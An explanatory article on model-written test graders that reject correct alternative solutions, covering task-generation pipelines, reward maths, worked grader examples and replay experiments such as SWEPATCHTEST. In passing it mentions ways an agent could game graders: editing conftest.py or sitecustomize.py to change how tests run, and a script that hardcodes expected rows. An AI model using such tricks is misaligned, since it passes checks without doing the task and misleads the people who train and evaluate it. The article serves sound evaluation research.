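# Over-strict model-written graders that reject correct alternative solutions

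## How a language model writes a grader, and when the grader is too strict

An automatic grader is code that decides whether an attempt at a task passes. For programming and command-line tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests that run either on the submitted code or on whatever the attempt left in a container, which is a sealed, disposable copy of a small computer system. Developers use graders to score language models on benchmarks and to train them by reinforcement learning, where the grader's verdict is the reward.

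Good tests take people a long time to write. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, says that contributors to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, spent thousands of hours developing and reviewing hundreds of tasks. Training requires many more, so language models now write tasks and graders too. Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Task*, had an agent produce about 15,000 complete task packages. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a large open model, describes thousands of model-written terminal tasks for reinforcement learning. A grader counts as model-written if a language model wrote its code, even if a person checked it afterwards.

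A grader is over-strict when it fails work for differing from what the grader's author expected, even though the work meets every stated requirement. For example, the work might have the right numbers under a different key name, or fix the bug in a different file.

### From a topic to a reward

*LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used in its pipeline. The pipeline starts with only a subject area, such as data science. A model invents a task in that area, and a filter drops ideas that are vague or need hardware the container lacks. Five agents then work in sequence, and each can read the logs of the earlier stages.

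1. The first agent rewrites the idea as a testable instruction. It fixes absolute file paths and spells out output formats, down to JSON keys, CSV columns and floating-point precision.
2. The second builds the container and fills it with input files.
3. The third writes a script that carries out the whole task. This is the reference solution, the one worked solution that comes with a task. (In code-repair tasks, where the job is to fix a bug in an existing project, people call it the reference patch or gold patch.) A script that runs is evidence that the task is possible.
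4. The fourth agent has the instruction, the container and the reference solution in front of it, and writes the tests. One file holds the checks. Another runs them and writes the reward, 1 or 0, to a log.
5. The last agent sets time and memory limits.

The policy (the model in training) then gets the instruction and the container, but it cannot see the reference solution or the hidden tests. It issues commands until it finishes or runs out of time, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. The tests then inspect the final state of the container and return 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, so an otherwise correct attempt can fail because of a single misnamed key.

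Pipelines vary in where their tasks come from and in how they use the grader's verdict. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from sources such as Stack Overflow questions, and *TERMINALWORLD* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of developers' real terminal sessions. *SETA* replaces the pass/fail verdict with the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. Pan and colleagues keep the rollouts that passed, filter them further, and train a smaller model to imitate the rest instead of using reinforcement learning, so a correct rollout that the grader fails is left out of their training data.

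Several of these projects train with a group-based method, and the best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shen and colleagues use. In GRPO a reward has no meaning on its own. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each rollout against the others in its group. If the group's rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ receives the advantage

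$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely, and the magnitude sets the size of the update. If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round, which is why Shen and colleagues filter out such groups. The objective in *GLM-5* subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With either method, when the grader fails a correct rollout in a group where others pass, the update makes that rollout's correct actions less likely.

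### Counting wrong verdicts

Suppose a grader judges 100 submissions to a task, of which 40 are in fact correct.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct submission | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Incorrect submission | 3 (false positives) | 57 (true negatives) | 60 |

A false negative is a correct submission that the grader fails, and a false positive is an incorrect one that it passes. The false-negative rate is the share of *correct* submissions that the grader fails, which here is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The same ten errors are 10% of all submissions and about 15% of all failures. These percentages are easy to confuse with the false-negative rate, but they change when the policy improves, even if the grader stays the same. If 80 submissions were correct instead of 40, with the same mix of solutions, the grader would wrongly fail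 20. The false-negative rate would still be 25%, but false negatives would rise from 10% to 20% of all submissions.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) writes the quantity as a formula. For a test suite $T$ and a pool $\mathcal{P}^+$ of implementations that some independent check has found valid,

$$\text{false-negative rate}(T) = \frac{\text{number of } p \in \mathcal{P}^+ \text{ that } T \text{ fails}}{|\mathcal{P}^+|}$$

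Under that definition, whether a grader counts as too strict depends heavily on which solutions are in the pool. If the pool consists of near-copies of the reference solution, almost any grader will look lenient. Someone also has to verify that the solutions in the pool are correct without using the grader, which usually takes the most work.

Published figures often give the share of valid solutions that a grader passes, rather than the share it rejects. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this as a true positive rate, and *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it as a "correct patch acceptance rate". Subtracting either from 100% gives approximately the false-negative rate. It isn't exact because in both papers a grader also gets no credit when it crashes or times out, which is not quite the same as rejecting a solution.

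The share of tasks with faulty tests doesn't show how many valid patches would fail, because a faulty test might reject one valid patch in fifty or all fifty. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) illustrates this with SWE-ABS, a project that adds tougher tests to an existing benchmark. Its developers inspected 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch.

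Over-strict graders make systematic errors, which depend on a feature of the submission. For example, a test that accepts only one key name will reject every correct solution that uses another, and a policy can learn to avoid the other names. Random errors, such as a test timing out on a busy machine, are equally likely for any submission.

### Over-strict, broken or underspecified

One task in the dataset of Shen and colleagues asks for a shell script that archives a set of project folders and writes a JSON report. The instruction says in plain English that the report should include counts of projects archived and skipped, and an entry for each archive with its name, size and status, but it gives no key names. The tests look up `archived_successfully` and `skipped_oversized`, require the status to be `ok`, and require each entry's name to end in `.zip`. In all five of its attempts, GPT-5.4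 used the keys `successfully_archived` and `skipped`, put `success` or `archived` for the status, left off the `.zip`, and failed the same two tests.

This grader is over-strict rather than broken, since it passes at least one solution and fails others that meet every stated requirement. A broken grader passes no correct solution, often not even the reference solution, perhaps because the expected value is wrong or the test looks for a file that cannot exist. Here the reference solution passes, and so would any other script that happened to use the same four strings. Both faults can give the policy a row of zeros. Running the reference solution against the tests exposes an ordinary broken grader, but not an over-strict one. It also misses a broken grader whose tests encode a mistake in the reference solution, so that the wrong answer passes and every right answer fails. Over-strict and broken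 graders can be hard to separate in aggregate figures. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, most false rejections came from graders that failed everything, including the reference solution.

The archive task also fits a third description, an underspecified instruction, because the instruction omits something that the tests require. This is the same mismatch between instruction and tests, so either adding the four strings to the instruction or making the test accept any sensible key name would fix it. Bercovich describes the same choice and thinks tightening the instruction is usually simpler because verifiers are the hard part. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of code-repair tasks, adds naming hints to the problem description when tests expect particular names. When the pipeline of Chu and colleagues adjusts a test, it copies the change into the instruction where necessary.

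Either the task description or the tests can be changed to fix the problem, so either can be blamed for it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) labels a task underspecified if necessary information can be inferred only from the patches. Lu and colleagues blame the tests when correct patches are rejected because of how they are implemented. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about a task and still classify it differently.

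The overlap is not complete, though. In one case that Yin and colleagues describe, a customer-service task explicitly permitted a read-only query, but the model-written grader left that query off its list of allowed tools and rejected all nine valid solutions it was tested on. The instruction was already right, so rewording it would not help. The grader is also the thing to fix when a test depends on variable names or control flow, a risk that *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes for model-written tests. Adding those details to the instruction would turn the task into a copying exercise. But if an instruction asks for a list of "large" transactions and never gives a threshold, only the instruction can be fixed, because no amount of tolerance in the tests will separate right answers from wrong ones.

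### Why the tests come out strict

The most obvious cause is that the agent writes the tests after seeing the reference solution, so it can check for anything that solution happened to do. Peng and colleagues warn that a test suite written at this point "can easily overfit to that specific implementation". Bercovich sees the same problem in Terminal-Bench submissions and traces it to verifiers that authors built by working backwards from one answer, so it is hardly unique to models.

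Some pipelines tie the grader more closely to the reference solution for good reasons. The agent of Chu and colleagues records the file system before and after the reference solution runs, and fits its tests to the difference. This keeps the model from inventing outcomes that never occur. But the difference also includes incidental traces of that one run, which the agent has to separate from the outputs the task requires. The agent is instructed to avoid brittle checks such as timestamps and exact matches on transient output.

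Lu and colleagues call the result "solution bias", which they define as the implementation-dependent rejection of correct patches. The definition covers only the effect, not the cause the name suggests, so it also fits graders that are too strict even though their author saw no solution. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instruction and the environment but withheld the reference solution, and all 19 wrote graders that rejected invalid work more reliably than they accepted valid work. Some of the code-repair graders required particular patch contents or a particular place for the repair before running any functional check. Even without a reference solution, the models seem to have written graders around a particular solution. They tested their graders, but often on sample solutions of their own that shared the same mistaken assumptions.

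Model-written graders may also be too strict because they check for the behaviour of one particular program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports earlier findings that model-written assertions tend to capture what a program does rather than what its author intended. Test generators from before language models, such as EvoSuite and Randoop, did this by design, assuming that the current code was correct and recording its behaviour. Such tests work well for catching accidental changes to one program, but badly for judging a different program that solves the same problem.

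Models probably also write strict checks because they are easier to write, though this is conjecture. For a line such as `assert status == "ok"`, the model needs only one known value, which it can get by running the reference solution. For a tolerant check, it must decide which other words are acceptable and write code to recognise them. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating verifiers, instructs its models to use the weakest comparison that still separates correct from wrong solutions, and forbids exact equality on any field where the task does not explicitly require an exact match. That rule would make little sense if models did not tend to use exact equality unprompted.

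A typical pipeline does little to catch an over-strict grader. The usual checks confirm that the reference solution passes and that an empty attempt fails, but neither tests a second correct solution. In the pipeline of Shen and colleagues, the same agent wrote the archive task's solution and its tests, so the two agreed on four strings that appeared nowhere in the instruction. Asking the agent to review its own instruction for ambiguity consistently failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns that strengthening tests to catch bad work may make them reject valid alternatives, especially when the tests are generated from the reference patch.

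### When strictness is fair

An exact check is legitimate when the instruction states what the check requires. If the instruction says to write `/app/output.csv` with a column `total` to two decimal places, a submission that names the column `sum` doesn't follow the instruction. This is why Peng and colleagues fix paths and formats in their first stage, and Chu and colleagues also require the instruction to name output paths and formats.

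According to *Relic* (2026), a fair grader may use hidden test instances but not hidden requirements. If the specification says a program must handle all valid JSON, an unseen JSON file is a fair test. But if the specification lists only JSON and CSV, a test that uses YAML adds a requirement. So does a test that accepts only one unpublished wording of a log line when the instructions just ask for an error log.

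A submission may also have to keep a format because another program depends on it. Suppose a nightly billing job reads `invoices.csv` and looks for a column called `customer_id`. Renaming the column to `client` breaks the billing job, so a test can rightly fail a submission that does this. The instruction doesn't have to name the column if it requires the billing job to keep working and the policy can read the job's code in the container.

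An instruction doesn't have to state every assumption behind a test. Bercovich recalls a language model reviewer that flagged an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed a person was shorter than three metres. How much to leave to common sense is a matter of judgement, so competent people will sometimes disagree about whether a check is too strict. Bercovich also objects to some strict checks that are fair. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in an amount field, the task has measured whether the agent followed a format, which is seldom what its author wanted to test.

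## Close reading of single graders: outputs, paths, orderings and implementation details

Over-strict checks come in four main kinds. The grader may compare the whole output with one exact text, open a file at a path the instruction never gave, accept only one order of results, or depend on a detail of the submitted code, such as a function name. The example below, an invented small task with an eight-line grader, contains all four.

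### An invented task with a strict grader

The instruction is:

> Write `/app/report.py`. Running `python report.py` in `/app` should read `users.json` and save one CSV file, anywhere under `/app`, with the columns `name` and `age`, listing everyone over 30.

The file `users.json` lists Chloe (41), Ben (28), Ana (34), Dev (30) and Eli (52), in that order, so the report should contain Chloe, Ana and Eli. The reference solution filters the list in a function called `users_over`, sorts people from oldest to youngest, and saves the result as `/app/output/report.csv`, but the instruction doesn't specify the function, the order or the path.

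A language model that had just read the reference solution might write the grader below. A shell script runs `report.py` and then starts the tests from the same folder, so that they can import `report.py`.

```python
1  import csv
2  from report import users_over
3
4  def test_report():
5      text = open("/app/output/report.csv").read()
6      rows = list(csv.reader(text.splitlines()))
7      assert [row[0] for row in rows[1:]] == ["Eli", "Chloe", "Ana"]
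8      assert text == "name,age\nEli,52\nChloe,41\nAna,34\n"
```

This grader would pass the usual checks, because it accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty attempt. Four more submissions each list the right people with the right ages, but differ from the reference solution in one way that the instruction allows.

| Submission | How it differs from the reference solution | Where it fails | Error |
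|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaves out the newline at the end of the file | Line 8 | `AssertionError` |
| B | Saves the file as `/app/report.csv` | Line 5 | `FileNotFoundError` |
| C | Keeps people in the order of `users.json` | Line 7 | `AssertionError` |
| D | Filters inside the main loop, with no `users_over` function | Line 2 | `ImportError` |

B and D fail with errors that look like bugs in the submission. Someone skimming the logs would probably blame the policy.

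If someone deleted line 7, C would still fail, because line 8 also requires a specific order. So finding one line that rejects a correct submission doesn't prove that it is the only one. To check for others, someone has to remove that line and run the grader again.

The grader is also too lenient, because it would pass a script that ignores `users.json`, writes the three expected rows to the expected path and defines an empty function called `users_over`.

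### The same grader, rewritten

This version checks what the instruction asks for:

```python
import csv, json, subprocess
from pathlib import Path

APP = Path("/app")

def run_report(users):
    for old in list(APP.rglob("*.csv")):
        old.unlink()
    (APP / "users.json").write_text(json.dumps(users))
    subprocess.run(["python", "report.py"], cwd=APP, check=True, timeout=60)
    [report] = APP.rglob("*.csv")
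    with report.open(newline="") as f:
        return sorted((row["name"], int(row["age"]))
                      for row in csv.DictReader(f))

def test_report():
    users = [{"name": "Uma", "age": 31}, {"name": "Raj", "age": 30},
             {"name": "Lee", "age": 67}, {"name": "Bo", "age": 12}]
    assert run_report(users) == [("Lee", 67), ("Uma", 31)]
```

All four submissions pass. The grader reads the file with a CSV parser, so a missing final newline or quotation marks around the values make no difference. It searches `/app` for the file instead of assuming a path. It sorts the rows before comparing them, and it compares them as lists rather than sets so that it still detects a person who appears twice. It runs the program itself, rather than importing a helper function, on people who were not in the data given to the policy. The script with the three hardcoded rows therefore fails.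 A program that uses `>=` instead of `>` also fails, because Raj is exactly 30.

Some cases still require judgement. In much of Europe, spreadsheet programs save CSV files with semicolons between the values, and this grader would reject such a file. Adding "comma-separated" to the instruction would remove the ambiguity. The instruction could also give the file's path, as in the pipeline of Peng and colleagues. This is simpler than searching for the file.

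### Exact outputs

Real graders contain the same faults. A single case can show exactly how a check rejects correct work, but not how common such checks are, because people publish the clearest cases. Yin and colleagues traced rejections to unjustified checks in 16 model-written graders. They chose these graders to explain failures already observed, and they warn that the selection doesn't show how common the problem is.

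One of the plainest cases comes from tests that people wrote. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of coding tasks taken from the histories of real software projects, and its tests come from the developers' own pull requests (proposed code changes). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of that benchmark, describes a task about converting table-of-contents entries to Markdown text. The prompt is precise about spacing, and its example output begins with one space:

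`"[space]| Chapter 1 | 1"`

The hidden tests require two:

`"[space][space]| Chapter 1 | 1"`

Strictly speaking, this grader is broken, because a model that follows the prompt exactly will fail. A model could pass by ignoring the example, perhaps because it remembers the original code.

Models write exact checks of this sort too. In the archive task described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote tests for four strings that the instruction never gave. One of the two failing tests joins the archive folder to the `name` field in each entry of the report and checks that a file exists at that path. GPT-5.4 had written `cli-tool` where the test required `cli-tool.zip`, so the test failed before reaching the lines that compare file sizes and hashes, which are the parts of the report that are hard to get right.

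Sometimes the strictness is in how the grader reads a value. In one case from Yin and colleagues, the task was to call a DNA-analysis tool whose documentation makes the argument `mutation_type` optional, with `insertion` as the default. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a grader that fetched each argument with this line:

```python
actual_val = actual_args.get(key, "")
```

If a submission relied on the default, the grader compared an empty string with `insertion` and failed the submission. This happened to four of the nine correct submissions. The model had tested its grader, but every correct example it tried set the argument explicitly.

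Another grader in the same collection, written by GPT-6-astra, had to check whether a shop order contained three office items. Its keyword list included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two of the three items and rejected all nine correct submissions.

An exact comparison also needs the right answer, and a model writing a grader may not have it. *Veritas* describes an airline task in which a customer with silver membership books a basic-economy ticket and asks to use her full free baggage allowance. The policy gives her one bag. Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.2, could not see the policy when it wrote the grader, so it looked through existing bookings, found that no basic-economy passenger had a bag, and concluded that the allowance was zero:

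```python
if new_res.get("total_baggages") != 0:
    return False
```

The grader then rejected a correct booking with one bag. The bookings showed what travellers had chosen, not what the policy allowed.

Graders in the same paper failed similarly on a protein task, in which the solver has to predict which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature. The official test accepts only the exact answer. Two model-written graders also required an exact match, but to a wrong answer. One computed its answer from a rule fitted to the training examples, and the other listed a guess. Both rejected the reference solution, although the instructions prohibited inventing a reference answer. The grader that *Veritas* produced checked only the format and whether each predicted position held the right amino acid (cysteine). It accepted the reference solution but would also accept a wrong selection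 of cysteines. When the grader's author can't work out the answer, loosening the comparison avoids a false negative at the risk of a false positive.

### Paths

A sample task from Shen and colleagues, also written by Claude Opus 4.6, asks for repairs to a Java program that counts events by month. The instruction lists the program's files under `environment/` and requires that the program create `report.txt`, without naming a folder. The test opens one fixed location:

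```python
REPORT_PATH = "/home/ubuntu/project/report.txt"
```

This usually works because the container starts in `/home/ubuntu/project` and the program writes to whatever folder it runs in. But the container has no `environment/` folder. A policy that followed the instruction literally, created one and ran the repaired program there would produce the right totals in the wrong place. The model's earlier draft of the task gave the full path, but the final instruction omits it. Shen and colleagues print the task as an ordinary sample, so this failure is inferred from the code, not recorded.

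The tests also require lines in the form `2011-04: 3`, which the instruction doesn't mention either. That check is fair because the policy can read the faulty program, which already writes its lines in that form. The folder is harder to infer because the instruction points somewhere else.

Some pipelines check for brittle paths but treat them as a minor problem. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) prints the checklist that a language model uses to review newly written tests. A test gets only a warning if it compares exact paths when it could compare just the file name, but it fails if it has a missing import or a hard-coded value that differs from the reference solution's output. The checklist doesn't flag a hard-coded value that matches the reference solution, even if the instruction never mentions it, so a reviewer following it would not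 fail the strict CSV grader above.

In code-repair tasks, the path that matters may be the location of the edit. One of the clearest model-written examples is a grader that GPT-6-astra produced for a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Yin and colleagues found that it rejected any patch touching a file whose name matched this condition:

```python
path.endswith(('conftest.py', 'sitecustomize.py', '__init__.py'))
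```

The aim was presumably to stop cheating. A patch could use `conftest.py` to change how the tests run, or `sitecustomize.py` to run code whenever Python starts. But `__init__.py` is a normal place for source code, and the reference repair edits `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`. The grader rejected all four correct submissions before running any of them. (The four are one repair with superficial variations, so this is really one mistake counted four times.)

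The model had tested this grader on a correct patch to another file, `query.py`, which passed. More tests on `query.py` would not have exposed the problem. When run in a different agent program, Claude Code, the same model wrote a grader that protected the test files and then checked what the code did. That grader accepted all four correct submissions and rejected all ten incorrect ones, so the blanket ban on `__init__.py` caught nothing in this set that the better grader missed.

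The error can also come from a list of permitted folders. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, one grader written by GPT-6-astra omitted `lib/mpl_toolkits/` from its list, and another treated Python files there as protected. The correct repair edits the 3D plotting code in that folder, so both graders rejected it.

### Order

A database query that doesn't ask for sorted results may return its rows in any order, but tests often assume a particular one. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Mistral model extend the test files of four database systems, then ran the new tests repeatedly to find flaky ones, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Of 115 flaky tests they examined by hand, 72 relied on an order the system did not guarantee.

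Older models wrote these tests for database software, not for grading agents, and the 63% is a share of only the flaky tests. The same mechanism also applies to agent graders. The check produces random errors if the order changes from run to run, and systematic errors if each submission has its own stable order, as submission C does. Running the grader several times on the reference solution would reveal the random errors but not the systematic ones.

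Models can also pick up bad assumptions from example tests. When Berndt and colleagues planted an unreliable check in existing test files, the models copied it into about two-thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database, and half of those for MySQL, an open-source one.

Order is sometimes part of the task. If an instruction asks for the ten largest files, largest first, the grader should check the sequence but accept either order for files of the same size. Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they screen tasks for their benchmark. They use a language model to review the official tests for checks on "incidental" ordering, private helper functions, exact call sequences and the location of the patch.

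### Names and structure inside the code

Line 2 of the invented grader has a well-known counterpart in tests that people wrote. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and part of it draws class diagrams. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, and asked to see something like `a : String` in the output. The developers fixed this with the help of a new function, `get_annotation`. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real code repairs, turned the report into a task called `pylint-4551`, and its hidden tests begin with this import:

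```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The test file imports `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the result. The import fails while Python is loading the file, so none of its tests run. A submission could therefore draw perfect diagrams and still fail, because the diagrams are never compared.

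The developers did nothing wrong by importing their own function, because they were testing their own change and the function existed. The test became over-strict when the benchmark applied it to other people's solutions.

*When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters*, a blog post about coding benchmarks, describes a similar case in SWE-Bench Pro, again with tests written by people. The original developers moved some logic into a helper function called `parseRpmQfLine`. An agent put the same logic directly where the program needed it. The tests referred to `parseRpmQfLine`, which the prompt never mentioned, so the code failed to compile and the grader rejected a working fix.

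Correct repairs can differ far more than this. Lu and colleagues describe a bug in the database Redis that let scripts pass a number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only plain integers. Two patches that passed the official tests had almost no text in common. One changed how the scripting code formats numbers, and the other changed a condition in a separate number-conversion library. A test that runs the script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, but a test that checks for a call to a particular helper function might reject one of them.

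Model-written graders can also depend on internal names, though it is sometimes unclear whether this is a mistake. For another Django task, GPT-6-astra wrote four graders that required an old internal function, `trim_docstring`, to remain available. The reference repair replaced it with a function from Python's standard library, so all four graders rejected that repair. Yin and colleagues left these graders out of their count of unjustified checks. Other code might have relied on the old function, and the available materials didn't make it fully clear whether a repair had to preserve it.

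They also excluded a grader for a task in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, where the agent had to send a movie recommendation. The grader rejected any solution containing an `import` statement, so it failed the solution it was given, which began with two imports, without running it. The ban had seemed harmless because the model's own test solution had no imports. Here too, the materials didn't fully specify what form a solution could take.

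### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Some tests go beyond the task by checking how the program behaves in situations the instruction doesn't cover, rather than checking format or internal structure. OpenAI called these "wide" tests, as opposed to "narrow" ones like the `get_annotation` import. In a later audit, it renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts", which attributes the problem with wide tests to the task description instead of the test.

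In one case, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with a function in a single change. The benchmark's task description covers only one of them, but its human-written tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

A grader can also impose requirements that nobody wrote down. MBPP+ is a collection of short Python problems with many additional tests. The expected answers come from one canonical solution, so any quirk of that solution becomes a requirement. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a problem whose canonical solution included the condition `el[1:].islower()`, which requires lower-case letters after the first character. The problem statement has no such condition, and code that follows the statement fails 38 of the 111 additional tests. Another problem requires an integer as input,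 but three of its tests supply decimal values such as `1000000.0`, which crash a solution written for integers.

The model-written test for the web server Caddy in Lu and colleagues' benchmark both rejected correct code and accepted incorrect code, according to the official labels. Caddy's `default_bind` setting lists the network addresses the server should use. A user reported that the server wouldn't start if the setting contained more than one address. The fix had to allow several addresses while letting individual sites override them.

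GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed with the reference patch. But the test also required Caddy to report an error if `default_bind` was empty, which the issue doesn't mention and the official tests don't check. It therefore rejected a patch that did everything the user asked and passed the official tests. Across all the patches collected for the task, the test accepted 49.1% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the incorrect ones.

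One of the patches that Lu and colleagues count as false positives may be correct. The model's test ignores the order of the addresses, while the official tests check it. But the issue doesn't mention address order, so unless order matters to Caddy for some other reason, the official tests are over-strict here and the patch is correct.

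## Experiments that replay correct solutions against model-written tests

To measure how often model-written tests reject correct solutions, researchers collect many solutions to the same task and decide which are correct without using those tests. They then run the tests on all the solutions and count the correct ones that fail.

### SWEPATCHTEST

The largest experiment of this kind is SWEPATCHTEST, from Lu and colleagues. They started with 1,144 code-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs in a range of programming languages) and DeepSWE (new tasks that engineers wrote from scratch). A language model reviewed each task's official tests, people checked its conclusions, and the team removed tasks whose tests were weak or tied to one implementation. They also removed easy tasks, where a panel of agents could consistently write a test that failed on the buggy code and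 passed with the reference patch. This left 619 tasks in ten programming languages.

The patches came from attempts by 23 models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-6-astra. Lu and colleagues reran the official tests on each patch and labelled it correct if it passed. They removed near-duplicates by comparing the patches' text and kept at most 128 correct and 128 incorrect patches per task. The final pools hold 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones, an average of about 45 and 89 per task.

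The surviving patches can differ a lot even when they edit the same function. In Hugo, a program that builds websites, a `#` in a file path could cut the path short. One correct patch escapes the `#` before Hugo parses the path. Another escapes each segment of the path separately and then rejoins the segments.

Twelve combinations of model and coding agent then wrote a test suite for every task. Each suite ran unchanged on the buggy code, the reference patch and all the candidate patches. A run passes if every test passes, and fails if at least one test fails consistently. Otherwise it is unresolved, for example because it timed out or produced no output.

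For task $i$, let $P_i^{ok}$ be the correct patches and $P_i^{bad}$ the incorrect ones. The suite $T_i$ gets two scores:

$$c_i = \frac{\text{number of } p \in P_i^{ok} \text{ that } T_i \text{ passes}}{|P_i^{ok}|}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{number of } p \in P_i^{bad} \text{ that } T_i \text{ fails}}{|P_i^{bad}|}$$

The correct patch acceptance rate (CAR) and wrong patch detection rate (WDR) average these over the $N = 619$ tasks, so every task has equal weight however many patches it has:

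$$\text{CAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad \text{WDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

Let $g_i = 1$ if the suite fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference patch, and 0 otherwise. Most earlier benchmarks of test writing stopped at that check, or didn't get that far. The joint validation rate (JVR) also requires the right verdict on every candidate patch:

$$\text{JVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,g_i = 1 \text{ and } c_i = 1 \text{ and } w_i = 1\,]$$

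Here are the results for eight of the twelve configurations, in percent:

| Model that wrote the tests | Right on buggy code and reference patch | Wrong patches detected (WDR) | Correct patches accepted (CAR) | Tasks with every correct patch accepted | Joint validation (JVR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29 | 88.57 | 50.20 | 28.59 | 9.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11 | 83.74 | 62.19 | 30.37 | 7.92 |
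| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17 | 85.91 | 66.76 | 31.34 | 7.11 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12 | 80.24 | 40.64 | 22.94 | 5.98 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.60 | 84.69 | 61.68 | 30.21 | 5.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.03 | 82.53 | 49.36 | 27.95 | 4.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.89 | 80.53 | 44.62 | 22.94 | 3.88 |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77 | 85.36 | 53.55 | 25.04 | 3.72 |

GPT-5.6-sol has the best joint score, 9.21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 11.5%. Its lead over the two Claude models is not statistically significant. All eight configurations detect wrong patches more reliably than they accept correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't in the table, does about equally well on both. Its suites detect 74.12% of wrong patches and accept 76.47% of correct ones, and its joint score is 5.49%.

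A joint score under 10% sounds dreadful, but the bar is high. A suite has to judge about 130 patches without a single mistake. There is also some sign of a trade-off. GPT-5.6-sol's suites accepted every correct patch on 28.59% of tasks and rejected every incorrect patch on 47.66%. If the two were independent, they would coincide on about 14% of tasks, which is more than the joint score. Some of the suites that accept everything correct are probably accepting nearly everything. (The joint score also requires the right result on the buggy code and the reference patch, which explains part of the gap.)

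GPT-5.6-sol's test suites accepted 79.19% of correct patches on SWE-bench Multilingual but only 34.26% on DeepSWE. They detected 82.57% of wrong patches on SWE-bench Multilingual and 96.82% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE has different kinds of tasks and fewer correct patches to test against, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

### How much of the shortfall is over-strictness

Overly strict tests account for only part of the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's 50.20% and 100%, so its tests are too strict for less than half of all correct solutions.

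Unresolved runs, which earn no credit but stay in the denominator, explain some of the 50 missing points but can't explain most of them. GPT-5.6-sol's suites returned a stable failure on 88.57% of wrong patches, so at most 11.43% of those runs were unresolved. If unresolved runs are about as common on correct patches, they explain at most 11 of the 50 points.

Broken suites probably explain more of the rejections. On 41% of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's suite gave the wrong result on either the buggy code or the reference patch. A suite that fails the reference patch may well fail every other correct patch too. DeepSWE looks like an extreme case. The suites gave the right result on both the buggy code and the reference patch for 38.18% of tasks there, close to the 34.26% acceptance rate. A suite that fails everything also gets a perfect score for detecting wrong patches.

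Lu and colleagues describe how to trace a disagreement to its cause, but they don't count the causes. Their averages do give a lower bound on how often a suite accepts the reference patch but not every other correct patch. GPT-5.6-sol's suites passed the usual check, rejecting the buggy code and accepting the reference patch, on 59.29% of tasks, but they accepted every correct patch on only 28.59%. The lower bound is therefore 30.7% of tasks for GPT-5.6-sol, and the same subtraction gives 36.8% for Claude Opus 5. For both models, that is more than half of the suites that passed the check.

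Those suites fit the definition of over-strict, unless the run was unresolved or the label was wrong. But one rejection among 45 patches is enough to put a suite in this group, so the bound doesn't measure how many patches each suite rejects. A cruder calculation gives a minimum for the average. Suppose GPT-5.6-sol's suites that were wrong on the buggy code or reference patch accepted no correct patches. The other 59.29% of its suites must then have accepted an average of 85% (50.20/59.29) to produce the overall average of 50.20%. That 85% is a maximum, because any correct patches the first group accepted would lower it. So GPT-5.6-sol's apparently sound suites failed to accept at least 15% of correct patches on average. For Claude Opus 5 the minimum is only 2%, and for several other models it is zero.

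The labels are another problem, because "correct" here means that a patch passed the official tests. A wrong patch can pass them, and rejecting it is then the right result. The official tests can also reject an unusual but correct patch. That patch is labelled incorrect, and a model's suite is scored as right for rejecting it too, which hides over-strictness. The Caddy case described earlier may include such a patch. Screening the official tests should have reduced both problems, but the correct pool is still skewed towards solutions that suit those tests.

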